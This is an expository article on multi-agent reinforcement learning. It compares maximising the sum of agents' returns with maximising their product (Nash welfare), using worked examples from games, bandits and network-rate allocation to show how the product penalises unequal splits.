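# Adding or multiplying agents' returns: sum and product welfare objectives in multi-agent learning

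## What are the sum and the product of agents' returns?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and each learns by trial and error to collect more reward. A designer who wants the group to do well needs a way to rank outcomes, even though the agents' rewards differ. The two most common ways are to add the agents' returns, meaning the reward each collects in the long run, or to multiply them. Economists call the sum utilitarian welfare and the product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. Often the same behaviour maximizes both. When it does not, maximizing the product gives a more even split, while maximizing the sum may leave one agent with nearly everything.

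### Stochastic games and expected returns

The standard model of a shared environment is the stochastic game, or Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it by a finite set of n agents, a finite set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function for each agent. At each step, all agents see the current state and act simultaneously. Their combined actions, called the joint action, determine the probability of each next state from the current one. Each agent i receives a reward r_i that depends on the state and the joint action. The process repeats from the new state, either until the game ends or without limit.

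The reward functions determine whether the agents' interests agree or conflict. One of the textbook's examples is a foraging task in which agents move around a grid and collect items. If the designer gives every agent a reward of +1 whenever any agent collects an item, they all have the same goal. The designer can instead give +1 only to the agents that took part in collecting the item, which puts the agents in competition because the others miss out on that reward.

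An agent's policy is its rule for acting: given what the agent has seen so far, it assigns a probability to each available action. The agents' policies taken together form the joint policy, π = (π_1, ..., π_n), which settles how the whole group behaves. Each joint policy gives each agent an expected return:

V_i(π) = E[ r_i at step 0 + γ × (r_i at step 1) + γ² × (r_i at step 2) + ... ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E denotes an average over the randomness in the environment and in any policies that randomise. Albrecht and colleagues, who write U_i for this quantity, express the average as a sum over every possible history of the game, with agent i's discounted total in each history weighted by that history's probability under π. An agent that earns 0.4 at every step forever, with γ = 0.9, has a return of 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.

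V_i depends on the whole joint policy π, so agent 1's return can fall sharply if agent 2 changes its policy, even when agent 1 keeps its own.

### Why "maximise return" is undefined for a group

With a single agent, each policy produces one return, and the best policy has the largest return. With n agents, each joint policy produces a list of n returns, and lists have no natural order. For example, agent 1 prefers (10, 1) to (4, 4), agent 2 prefers (4, 4), and the definition of a return doesn't determine which joint policy is better.

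The difficulty disappears if all agents receive the same reward, because their returns are then equal. It also disappears if there is only one agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes this point by setting n = 1 in each of the usual criteria for a good group outcome. Every criterion then reduces to maximising one payoff, which is why the normative questions don't arise in single-agent reinforcement learning. At the other extreme are two-agent zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is always the other's loss. The returns add up to zero whatever the agents do, so their sum cannot rank outcomes. The difficulty arises in the many games between these extremes, called general-sum games, where agents' interests partly overlap.

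Letting each agent pursue its own return doesn't avoid the choice of objective. The point where the agents settle is usually called a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, and it may be bad for everyone. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each either cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, with a total return of 2, although mutual cooperation would give 6. A designer who asks for an equilibrium in this game has therefore implicitly chosen the total of 2. Other games have many equilibria with quite different returns, so someone still has to choose among them.

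Pareto optimality is a more promising filter. A joint policy π′ Pareto-dominates π if every agent's return under π′ is at least as high as under π and at least one agent's return is strictly higher. A joint policy is Pareto-optimal if no other dominates it, which means that no agent can gain without another losing. This minimum requirement is hard to object to, because no agent gets a higher return from a dominated policy than from the one that dominates it.

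Pareto optimality still leaves many outcomes to choose from, however. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it rules out mutual defection but keeps the other three outcomes, including the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the same problem with Chicken, a game in which two drivers on a collision course each stay on course or leave it. They plot the expected returns of 900 joint policies, and the Pareto-optimal ones range from (7, 2) through (6, 6) to (2, 7). In a zero-sum game, every joint policy is Pareto-optimal. Pareto optimality doesn't specify how large a gain for one agent would make up for a given loss to another, and nearly all the interesting choices involve that trade-off.

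### Welfare functions, and the two objectives

A welfare function supplies the missing rate of exchange. It takes the n expected returns and gives back one real number, so that joint policies can once more stand in order from worst to best. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, who use such a function to choose among equilibria, write a broad family of them as

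W(π) = w_1 g_1(V_1(π)) + ... + w_n g_n(V_n(π))

where each w_i is a positive weight and each g_i is an increasing function. The weights let a designer count some agents for more than others; setting them all to 1 treats the agents alike. If each g_i is strictly increasing, any joint policy that maximises W over all the available ones is Pareto-optimal. For suppose another policy dominated it. Then no term of W would be lower under that other policy and at least one would be higher, so W would be higher too, and the first policy would not have been the maximiser after all.

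Taking g_i(x) = x, with equal weights, gives the sum objective:

maximise V_1(π) + ... + V_n(π)

Taking g_i(x) = log x gives the sum of the logarithms of the returns. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and since the logarithm always rises with its argument, whatever maximises this log-sum also maximises the product. That is the product objective:

maximise V_1(π) × ... × V_n(π), with every V_i(π) positive

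The condition on signs matters, because two negative returns multiply to a positive number and would look like a success.

A third way to write the product is as a geometric mean, the n-th root of V_1 × ... × V_n. Taking the root doesn't change any rankings, but it keeps the units simple. If returns are measured in points, the product for ten agents is in points to the tenth power, while the geometric mean is in points and can be compared with an ordinary average. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this form and places it between two extremes, the sum and the minimum, which counts only the worst-off party's return.

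*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other welfare functions, including the minimum, the product and a generalised Gini function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and weights each by its rank. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) describes the sum as the dominant approach to cooperation among learning agents, but proposes replacing it with the log-sum because the sum can be largest when the returns are split very unequally.

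The product has an older history outside machine learning. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derived it from a few assumptions about a fair bargain between two people, measuring each person's gain from what they would have if they failed to agree. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the idea from two bargainers to a whole society. Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan later used the log-sum in *Rate control in communication networks* (1998), under the name "proportional fairness", to describe how users might share a network's capacity.

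### What the textbook calls them

Different fields use different names for these two criteria. In their chapter on what counts as a solution to a game, Albrecht and colleagues call the sum of the agents' expected returns the "welfare" of a joint policy, W(π), and the product its "fairness", F(π). A joint policy that maximises the sum is "welfare-optimal", and one that maximises the product is "fairness-optimal". They chose these names because "welfare" usually refers to some total and "fairness" to how the agents share it. In a footnote, they add that the product is also called Nash social welfare.

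In one illustration, three joint policies give two agents returns of (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3). The sum is 6 for all three policies. The products are 5, 8 and 9, so the product is highest when the two agents get equal returns.

"Fairness" describes the product well in this example because the total return is fixed, but the label is a little misleading when the total can vary. Returns of (4, 5) have a product of 20 and returns of (4, 4) have a product of 16, although the second pair is more equal. Returns of (10, 10) and (3, 3) are both perfectly equal, but their products are 100 and 9. The product depends on the size of the total as well as how evenly it is divided, so it is a welfare function in the same sense as the sum.

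The textbook's definition also doesn't require returns to be positive, which is why a fairness-optimal joint policy need not be Pareto-optimal. If one agent gets zero whatever the group does, every product is zero, so every joint policy is fairness-optimal, including any that are Pareto-dominated. When all returns are positive, the product increases with each agent's return, so the argument above for increasing functions applies and every fairness-optimal joint policy is Pareto-optimal.

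Other papers use "welfare" differently. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026), unqualified "welfare" means the sum of the players' utilities. Kiremitci and colleagues use "social welfare" as the general term, with the sum and the product as two examples. *Emergence of Fair Leaders* classifies the product as a fairness measure but also calls it Nash social welfare. An algorithm that "maximises welfare" may therefore be maximising either the sum or the product, and the formula is a safer guide than the word. The names "sum objective" and "product objective" avoid this ambiguity.

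### A game with four outcomes

A small game, called the running game below, shows how the two objectives differ. Two agents each choose C (cooperate) or D (defect). The table gives each agent's return for each pair of choices, with agent 1's choice written first.

| Joint policy | V_1 | V_2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| (D, C) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| (C, D) | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
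| (D, D) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

C and D can also stand for entire policies in a stochastic game instead of single moves. Suppose two boats fish the same lake every day, where C means always taking a modest catch and D means always taking as much as the nets will hold. If γ = 0.9 and two modest boats earn 0.4 a day each, their expected returns are 4 and 4. If a greedy boat earns 1 a day beside a modest boat that earns 0.1, their returns are 10 and 1. Two greedy boats that earn 0.2 a day each get 2 and 2. The table then lists the expected returns of four joint policies, and everything said about V_1 and V_2 applies to it.

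Of these four outcomes, only (D, D) is not Pareto optimal, since both agents do better under (C, C). Two self-interested agents would also end up at (D, D), because D gives an agent a higher return than C whether the other agent plays C (10 rather than 4) or D (2 rather than 1). This outcome has the lowest sum and product in the table.

The sum is highest, at 11, when one agent defects and the other cooperates, regardless of which agent gets the 10. The product is highest, at 16, when both cooperate. When the outcome changes from (C, C) to (D, C), agent 1 gains 6 and agent 2 loses 3, so the sum rises by 3. The same change multiplies agent 1's return by 2.5 and agent 2's by 0.25, which multiplies the product by 0.625, from 16 to 10.

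In many familiar games, the same outcome has the highest sum and the highest product. In Chicken, (6, 6) has both the highest sum (12 against 9) and the highest product (36 against 14), and mutual cooperation has both in Garrido-Merchán's prisoner's dilemma. The running game's payoffs are in the same order as a prisoner's dilemma's, but it breaks one condition in Xu and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, that twice the payoff of mutual cooperation (here 8) must exceed the combined payoff of a defector and a cooperator (here 11). Xu and colleagues describe that condition as the group preferring mutual cooperation, which assumes that the group ranks outcomes by the sum. If the group ranked them by the product, it would prefer mutual cooperation in the running game too.

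The comparisons above cover only the four joint policies in the table, but agents can also randomise. If each independently plays D with probability 0.3, each has an expected return of 0.49 × 4 + 0.21 × 10 + 0.21 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 = 4.45, more than the 4 each gets from (C, C).

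## Why does a logarithm show that the product penalises imbalance?

The sum and the product are hard to compare directly because one adds the agents' returns and the other multiplies them. Taking the logarithm of the product turns it into a sum with one term for each agent. We can then compare the two objectives agent by agent and calculate exactly how much an unequal split lowers the product.

### Same ranking, different scale

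For positive returns,

log(V_1 × ... × V_n) = log V_1 + ... + log V_n

The log-sum ranks joint policies in the same order as the product, so it has the same maximiser. In the running game, the products 16, 10, 10 and 4 have natural logarithms of about 2.77, 2.30, 2.30 and 1.39. This holds for expected returns, which are fixed numbers for each joint policy. Taking the logarithm of each episode's return and then averaging can give a different ranking.

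The product penalises imbalance whether or not we take its logarithm. The pairs of returns (5, 5), (8, 2) and (9, 1) have the same total, but their products are 25, 16 and 9. If two agents' returns are m + d and m − d, their product is m² − d², so imbalance lowers the product by exactly d². Here m is 5 and d is 0, 3 or 4, which gives losses of 0, 9 and 16. There is no equally short formula for ten agents, so the logarithm becomes useful.

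Taking the logarithm of the total return does not make the sum fairer. (D, C) still scores higher than (C, C), at about 2.40 against 2.08, just as it did with 11 against 8. The penalty for imbalance appears only if we take the logarithm of each agent's return before adding.

### How much one more unit of return counts

Suppose agent i's return, V_i, rises by a small amount ΔV_i. The sum rises by ΔV_i, while the log-sum rises by about ΔV_i / V_i, because the slope of log V is 1/V. Each agent's marginal weight, meaning the rate at which the objective rises with that agent's return, is therefore 1 under the sum and 1/V_i under the log-sum.

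At (10, 1), the weights under the log-sum are 0.1 and 1, so a small gain for agent 2 counts ten times as much as the same gain for agent 1. Likewise, an extra 0.1 for agent 1 raises the product from 10 to 10.1, while an extra 0.1 for agent 2 raises it to 11. Some training methods multiply each agent's contribution to the policy gradient by its weight, 1/V_i.

If a change affects several agents, their contributions add up. A small change raises the product when

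ΔV_1 / V_1 + ... + ΔV_n / V_n > 0

For the product to rise, the percentage gains must exceed the percentage losses. Suppose the returns start at (8, 2), then agent 1 loses 0.4, which is 5% of its return, and agent 2 gains 0.12, which is 6%. The total falls by 0.28, but the product rises from 16 to about 16.11.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses this reasoning in a proof. In a multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, without knowing their payoffs in advance. In the paper's version, several agents share one policy for picking arms. Each agent has its own set of arms, and its decision share d_i is the probability that the policy picks an arm from that set. The objective is the product of these shares. An arm's score is the sum of 1/d_i over all agents whose sets include it. Moving a little probability from an arm with a lower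 score to one with a higher score raises the product.

For example, suppose that four agents want arm A and one wants arm B. If the policy picks A with probability p, the scores are 4/p and 1/(1 − p), which are equal at p = 0.8. The product is therefore largest when the lone agent gets its arm a fifth of the time. The sum of the five shares is 4p + (1 − p), which is largest at p = 1, where the lone agent never gets its arm.

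### Proportional fairness

The percentage rule is also the basis of proportional fairness, the criterion that Kelly, Maulloo and Tan proposed for communication networks. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, restate it for data rates. Applied to returns, it calls an outcome V* proportionally fair if every other available outcome V satisfies

(V_1 − V*_1) / V*_1 + ... + (V_n − V*_n) / V*_n ≤ 0

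so that no move away from V*, large or small, brings percentage gains that exceed the percentage losses.

Any outcome that meets this condition also maximises the product. The proof needs only the fact that log y ≤ y − 1, with equality only at y = 1. If we set y = V_i / V*_i for each agent and add up the inequalities, the change in the log-sum is at most the total percentage change, which is zero or less.

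The converse can fail if the available outcomes are only a few separate points. In the running game, (C, C) has the largest product of the four outcomes. Moving from there to (D, C) raises agent 1's return by 150% and lowers agent 2's by 75%, so the percentage changes add up to 75% even though the product falls from 16 to 10. None of the four outcomes is proportionally fair in the strict sense. The percentage rule is reliable only for small changes, and large changes require comparing the products themselves.

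The gap closes if the group can also mix outcomes. It can then move a small step from V* towards any other outcome V, and if the agents' percentage changes added up to more than zero, that step would raise the product, which V* already maximises. For instance, a central controller that chooses both agents' actions could toss a coin between (D, C) and (C, D), giving each agent an expected return of 5.5. Moving from (5.5, 5.5) to (D, C) gives one agent about 82% more and the other about 82% less, so the changes add up to exactly zero, and moving to (C, C) lowers each agent's return by about 27%. The rates in Mo and Walrand's network can also vary continuously, so the proportionally fair rates are the ones with the largest log-sum.

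### Moving return from one agent to another

The fact that log y ≤ y − 1 also shows that, for any number of agents, an equal split has the largest product for a given total. Let m be the ordinary mean of the returns and set y = V_i / m for each agent. The n values of y add up to n, so the n values of y − 1 add up to zero. The sum of log(V_i / m) is therefore at most zero, which rearranges to

(V_1 × ... × V_n)^(1/n) ≤ (V_1 + ... + V_n) / n

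This is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The two sides are equal only if every V_i equals m.

The inequality compares an unequal split only with a perfectly equal one, so it doesn't show that (8, 2) is better than (9, 1). The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle covers such cases. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* states it as a condition on welfare functions. Suppose one agent has return a, another has a larger return b, and an amount δ moves from the second to the first while everyone else's return stays the same. If δ is positive and smaller than the gap b − a, welfare must strictly rise.

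The product meets this condition, because

(a + δ)(b − δ) = ab + δ(b − a − δ)

and the last term is positive exactly when 0 < δ < b − a. Moving 1 from the better-off agent in (9, 1) adds 1 × (9 − 1 − 1) = 7, which takes the product from 9 to 16. Any other agents' returns multiply both sides by the same positive number, so the result holds for larger groups. The sum fails the condition, since a transfer doesn't change the total.

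Not everyone accepts the principle in every case. *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* (Creedy, 2021) points out that a transfer from the richest person to the second richest widens the distance between those two and everyone else, which some people wouldn't call equalising. Such a transfer still raises the product. If three agents have returns of 1, 10 and 20 and the third gives 4 to the second, the product rises from 200 to 224, while the worst-off agent's return stays at 1.

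Games also rarely allow lossless transfers. When agent 1 switches from D to C in the running game, the returns change from (10, 1) to (4, 4), so agent 1 gives up 6 and agent 2 receives only 3. The economist Tony Atkinson used a leaky bucket to ask how much loss of this kind a judge should tolerate. As Creedy explains, a judge who adds up logarithms would take a dollar from someone with twice another person's income as long as at least 50 cents reached the other person. This threshold is the ratio of their marginal weights, so it is exact only for small transfers. For a large transfer that lowers agent 1's return from 10 to 4, the product stays at 10 if agent 2's return rises from 1 to 2.5. Agent 2 then gains 1.5 from agent 1's loss of 6, so three quarters of the transfer can leak away before the product falls, whereas any leak lowers the sum.

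### The exact size of the penalty

The logarithm also splits the product into a part that depends on the total and a part that depends only on how the agents share it. Define L as the logarithm of the mean return minus the mean of the logarithms:

L = log((V_1 + ... + V_n) / n) − (log V_1 + ... + log V_n) / n

The last term is the logarithm of the geometric mean. Rearranging and undoing the logarithms gives

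geometric mean = ordinary mean × exp(−L)

L is a standard measure of inequality. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, calls it the mean log deviation, or Theil's second measure. L is zero if all returns are equal and positive otherwise, as the inequality of means implies. Doubling every return leaves L unchanged, so it measures relative differences, not the size of the total.

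| Returns | Ordinary mean | L | exp(−L) | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| (8, 2) | 5 | 0.223 | 0.8 | 4 |
| (9, 1) | 5 | 0.511 | 0.6 | 3 |
| (C, C): (4, 4) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| (D, C): (10, 1) | 5.5 | 0.553 | 0.575 | 3.16 |

Maximising the product therefore means maximising log(mean) − L, whereas maximising the sum means maximising log(mean) alone. In the running game, moving from (C, C) to (D, C) raises log(mean) by 0.318 but raises L by 0.553, so the product falls.

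The penalty can be large among trained agents too. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares several learning methods in Clean Up, a simulated game that Xu and colleagues also use. Agents earn reward only by collecting apples, but the apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and agents can't collect while cleaning. The paper attributes the gap in geometric means to the poorest agents rather than the size of the harvest, because the total returns it compares differ by at most a sixth, while some methods left one agent with almost nothing.

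If the returns are close together, L is about half the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. Each return equals m(1 + e_i), where m is the mean and e_i is the return's relative distance from it. For small e, log(1 + e) is about e − e²/2. The e_i average to zero, so L is about half the average of e_i². For (6, 4), the approximation gives 0.020, matching the exact value to three decimal places. It gives 0.18 for (8, 2) and 0.32 for (9, 1), against exact values of 0.223 and 0.511, so it understates the penalty when one of two agents has very little.

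The approximation also does not capture that L is larger when one agent's return is far below the others' than when it is equally far above them. Returns of (2, 5, 5) and (6, 3, 3) have the same mean, 4, and the same variance, so the approximation is 0.0625 for both. The exact values of L are 0.082 and 0.057.

Atkinson's inequality index, published in 1970, expresses the same penalty as a percentage. Atkinson asked what income, if everyone received it, would be as good as the actual distribution. The index is the proportion by which this "equally distributed equivalent" falls below the mean. When welfare is the sum of logarithms, the equivalent income is the geometric mean and the index is 1 − exp(−L), which is 0.2 for (8, 2) and 0.4 for (9, 1). An index of 0.2 means that the group could give up 20% of its total in return for equality without lowering the product. For example, (8, 2) and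 (4, 4) both have a product of 16.

According to Aaberge and sixteen co-authors (2017), Atkinson's paper radically changed how economists think about measuring inequality, although Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969. The index is appealing partly because it makes its value judgement explicit. Someone who disagrees with the 20% figure can choose a different welfare function and recalculate the index.

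### The product doesn't require equality

A large enough increase in the total can outweigh the penalty for imbalance. Moving from (10, 10) to (9, 12) raises the product from 100 to 108, because agent 2's return rises by 20% and agent 1's falls by only 10%. The penalty L rises by about 0.010, but the logarithm of the mean rises by 0.049. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Principal-Agent Problem with Third Party*, describe the product as a compromise that favours both a larger total and transfers that reduce inequality. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) notes that the product penalises inequality more gently than maximising the minimum does. Maximising the minimum would rule out the move to (9, 12), because that move lowers the worst-off agent's return from 10 to 9.

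The outcome with the highest product can still be unequal, as in Albrecht and colleagues' version of Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. The returns are (10, 7) if they meet at the first person's favourite place and (7, 10) if they meet at the second's. Both outcomes have a product of 70, the largest available when the two choose independently. The game also has an equilibrium in which both people randomise and get about 4.67 each, which is equal but has a product of only about 22.

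Maximising the product can equalise agents' shares of a resource rather than their returns. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) describes two jobs that compete for one machine. Suppose the first job earns 4 per hour of machine time, the second earns 1, and the first gets a fraction p of each hour. The product is 4p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, and this would be true even if the first job earned 400 per hour. Each job then gets half the machine's time, but their returns are 2 and 0.5. The sum is largest when the first job gets all the time. The returns are equal when the first job gets a fifth of the time, and each job then earns 0.8.

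The product doesn't guarantee any agent a minimum return either. For two agents, (1, 101) has a slightly larger product than (10, 10). In a large group, many small gains can offset one agent's heavy loss. If 100 agents each have a return of 10 and one of them drops to 5, the product still rises if the other 99 each gain about 0.71%. The gains needed to offset a loss grow without limit as an agent's return approaches zero, but the product still allows very unequal outcomes when all returns are above zero.

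### From the sum to the minimum

The sum and the log-sum belong to one family of objectives, which runs from ignoring inequality to caring only about the worst-off agent. Mo and Walrand introduced it for sharing network capacity, and Ju and colleagues apply it to agents' expected returns. The fairness parameter, α, is zero or more, and the objective is to maximise

F_α = (V_1^(1 − α) + ... + V_n^(1 − α)) / (1 − α), if α ≠ 1

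F_1 = log V_1 + ... + log V_n

Setting α = 0 gives the sum. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero. The logarithm is the natural replacement there, because subtracting the constant 1/(1 − α) from each agent's term doesn't affect the ranking, and the result, (V^(1 − α) − 1) / (1 − α), approaches log V as α approaches 1. For α above 1, the original formula's scores are negative but still rise with each agent's return.

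A small increase in agent i's return has weight 1/V_i^α. When the returns are (8, 2), the poorer agent's weight is equal to the richer agent's at α = 0, 4 times as large at α = 1, 16 times at α = 2 and about a million times at α = 10. As α grows without limit, the lowest return dominates the objective, and Mo and Walrand prove that the solution to their network problem approaches the one that maximises the minimum.

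They trace the fairness to the shape of the function applied to each rate: "It is the concavity of the function that forces fairness between users." A concave function rises less and less steeply, so giving more to someone who already has a lot adds little to the total. A function that rises more and more steeply favours imbalance. The sum of squares, for example, is 50 for (5, 5), 68 for (8, 2) and 82 for (9, 1).

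One of their examples is a network with two links and three connections. The long connection uses both links, and each of the two short connections uses one. If each link has a capacity of 1 and the long connection has rate x, each short connection can have 1 − x. Setting the marginal weights against each other gives (1 − x)/x = 2^(1/α), which leads to these rates:

| α | Long connection | Each short connection | Total |
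|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 (log-sum) | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.667 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 1.586 |
| α → ∞ (minimum) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Maximising the sum gives the long connection a rate of zero, since each unit it sends takes up capacity on both links. Maximising the minimum gives all three connections the same rate. Mo and Walrand observe that people disagree about which allocation is fair, because at equal rates the long connection uses more of the network than the others.

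Economists had already been using the same family for three decades. In Atkinson's index, the parameter that sets how much a judge dislikes inequality plays the role of α. For (8, 2), the equally distributed equivalent is 5 at α = 0, 4 at α = 1 and 3.2 at α = 2, and it approaches 2 as α grows. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* writes the family in terms of p = 1 − α and finds that the transfer principle holds for every p below 1. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) gives the condition as p at most 1, but p = 1 is the ordinary mean, which a transfer doesn't change, so it fails the strict version of the principle.

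Multi-agent learning papers still use this family. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) applies the formula to the reward each agent has accumulated so far, and *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) uses α-fairness to score agents in Cleanup and in Harvest, another simulated game.

In the running game, raising α changes the ranking twice. The lopsided outcomes, (D, C) and (C, D), rank first until α reaches about 0.635, when (C, C) overtakes them. At α = 1 they still rank above mutual defection, (D, D), with products of 10 against 4. By α = 2 they rank last, scoring −1.1 against −1 for (D, D), even though (D, D) has only about a third of their total return.

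## When do the two objectives choose different joint behaviour?

The geometric mean of the returns equals their ordinary mean times exp(−L), where L measures inequality. The sum and the product can therefore favour different outcomes only if the outcome with the highest total is more unequal than some alternative, by enough to outweigh its larger total. Many games have no such alternative, so the choice of objective makes no difference in them.

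### When one outcome is best on both

In a common-reward game, all n agents have the same expected return, V, so the sum is nV and the product is V^n. Both rise with V when V is positive, so the same joint policies maximise both. Garrido-Merchán adds that these are also the Pareto-optimal joint policies, which is why research on fully cooperative agents can state its objective unambiguously. If several joint policies are equally good, agents that choose separately must still settle on the same one.

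Agents with different rewards can also have an outcome that is best on both objectives, for example when the set of achievable returns is symmetric and convex. Symmetry means that if two agents can achieve returns (a, b), they can also achieve (b, a). Convexity means that they can achieve any weighted average of two achievable pairs of returns, such as the midpoint.

Take an outcome (a, b) with the largest possible sum. The midpoint between (a, b) and (b, a) gives each agent (a + b)/2 and has the same sum, so this equal split also maximises the sum. It has the largest product too, because no achievable outcome has a higher ordinary mean and the geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean. For more than two agents, the same argument works with the average over every ordering of the returns.

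If two agents divide 10 units of return between them, every division has the same sum, but only the equal split maximises the product. A designer who maximises the sum may therefore end up with a lopsided split.

In Albrecht and colleagues' version of Battle of the Sexes, the two outcomes in which the pair meets have returns of (10, 7) and (7, 10). These tie on both objectives, so neither objective helps the pair choose a place. When the two people choose independently, the achievable returns are symmetric but don't form a convex set. If both can follow the same coin toss, each expects 8.5. The sum is still 17, but the product of their expected returns rises from 70 to 72.25. In Chicken, the pair doesn't need a coin toss because (6, 6) is best on both objectives.

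### When the largest total leaves one agent with nothing

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the two objectives disagree. One policy gives two users utilities of 10 and 0, and another gives each of them 4. The first has the higher sum, 10 against 8, and the second has the higher product, 16 against 0. The disagreement depends on how little the second user gets. If the first policy gave that user x instead of 0, its product would be 10x, so it would rank first on both objectives once x exceeded 1.6.

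Giving the second user more weight in the sum can rank (4, 4) above (10, 0), but no single weight ranks it above both (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the second user's utility counts w times as much as the first user's, (4, 4) scores 4 + 4w, (10, 0) scores 10, and (0, 10) scores 10w. So (4, 4) beats (10, 0) only when w is above 1.5, and beats (0, 10) only when w is below 2/3. The product ranks (4, 4) first without any weighting, because it is 16 for (4, 4) and 0 for the other two.

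The paper opens with a story about this problem. A logistics company deploys a learning agent that maximises completed deliveries, and service to some locations gets worse. The engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those locations, but the agent then neglects other locations.

The product also gives awkward rankings at the extreme. It is zero for any outcome that leaves one agent with nothing, so (0.1, 0.1) ranks above (1,000, 0). *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) calculates the best outcome under each objective, assuming a central planner assigns the final agreements. Its solver requires every party's payoff to be at least slightly above zero so that the logarithms are defined. An outcome that leaves one party with almost nothing is still allowed, but its log-sum is very low.

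### Two jobs and one machine

Ju and colleagues' earlier example of two jobs sharing one machine also shows how objectives between and beyond the sum and the log-sum divide a resource. Suppose the first job now earns 10 per hour of machine time and the second earns 1. A central controller gives a fraction p of one hour to the first job, so the returns are 10p and 1 − p.

The sum, 1 + 9p, is largest at p = 1, where the first job gets all the time. Ju and colleagues point out that the second job may then wait indefinitely. The log-sum, log 10 + log p + log(1 − p), has slope 1/p − 1/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 1/2, so each job gets half the time. The minimum is largest where the two returns are equal, at p = 1/11. The first job yields ten times as much per hour, so it gets a tenth as much time as the second.

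The α-fair family connects these answers. If the jobs earn a and b per hour, setting the slope of F_α to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = (a / b)^((1 − α) / α)

With a = 10 and b = 1, the results are:

| α | First job's share of the time | Returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 1 | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 9.09 and 0.09 | 9.18 |
| 1 (log-sum) | 0.5 | 5 and 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 2.40 and 0.76 | 3.16 |
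| α → ∞ (minimum) | 0.091 | 0.91 and 0.91 | 1.82 |

At α = 0.5, each job gets time in proportion to its pay. At α = 1, the exponent is zero, so pay has no effect on how the time is divided. With n jobs, each gets 1/n of the time, because the pay rates only add constants to the sum of logs.

Equal time gives returns of 5 and 0.5. Whether that is fair depends on what the agents are entitled to. If the owners of the two jobs bought the machine together, half the time each is a natural division. If the agents live on their returns, a tenfold gap is harder to defend. However, each hour that the controller moves to the second job to close the gap lowers the first job's return by 10 and raises the second's by only 1.

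Maximising the sum gives the second job no time because every extra minute on the machine adds as much return as the last. If the returns were 10√p and √(1 − p), so that each extra minute added less than the one before, the sum would be largest with about 99% of the time for the first job. The product would still be largest with half the time for each.

### A majority and a minority

In the machine example, pay cancels out of the product, but the number of agents on each side does not. In *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hossain, Micha and Shah describe ten agents whose rewards depend on which of two arms a learner pulls. Four agents earn 1 from the first arm and nothing from the second, and the other six earn the reverse.

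If the learner pulls the first arm with probability p, the sum of the expected returns is 4p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 2p. This is largest at p = 0, so the learner always pulls the majority's arm and four agents never earn anything. Hossain and colleagues describe this as "the tyranny of the majority". The product of the expected returns, p⁴ × (1 − p)⁶, is largest at p = 0.4, so the learner pulls each group's arm in proportion to the group's size, as in the earlier bandit with five agents. The sum is then 5.2 instead of 6.

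Maximising the minimum would give each arm a probability of 0.5, even if nine agents wanted one arm and only one wanted the other. Hossain and colleagues say that people consider that objective too extreme. They also compare the problem to an election in which the agents are voters, the arms are candidates and a lottery picks the winner. Maximising the sum gives the most popular candidate every ticket, while maximising the product gives each candidate tickets in proportion to its number of supporters if each voter values only one candidate.

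Maximising the sum doesn't always favour the majority, because the sum also depends on how much each agent earns. If the four agents earned 100 each from the first arm, the sum would be largest at p = 1, where the other six would get nothing. The product would still be largest at p = 0.4.

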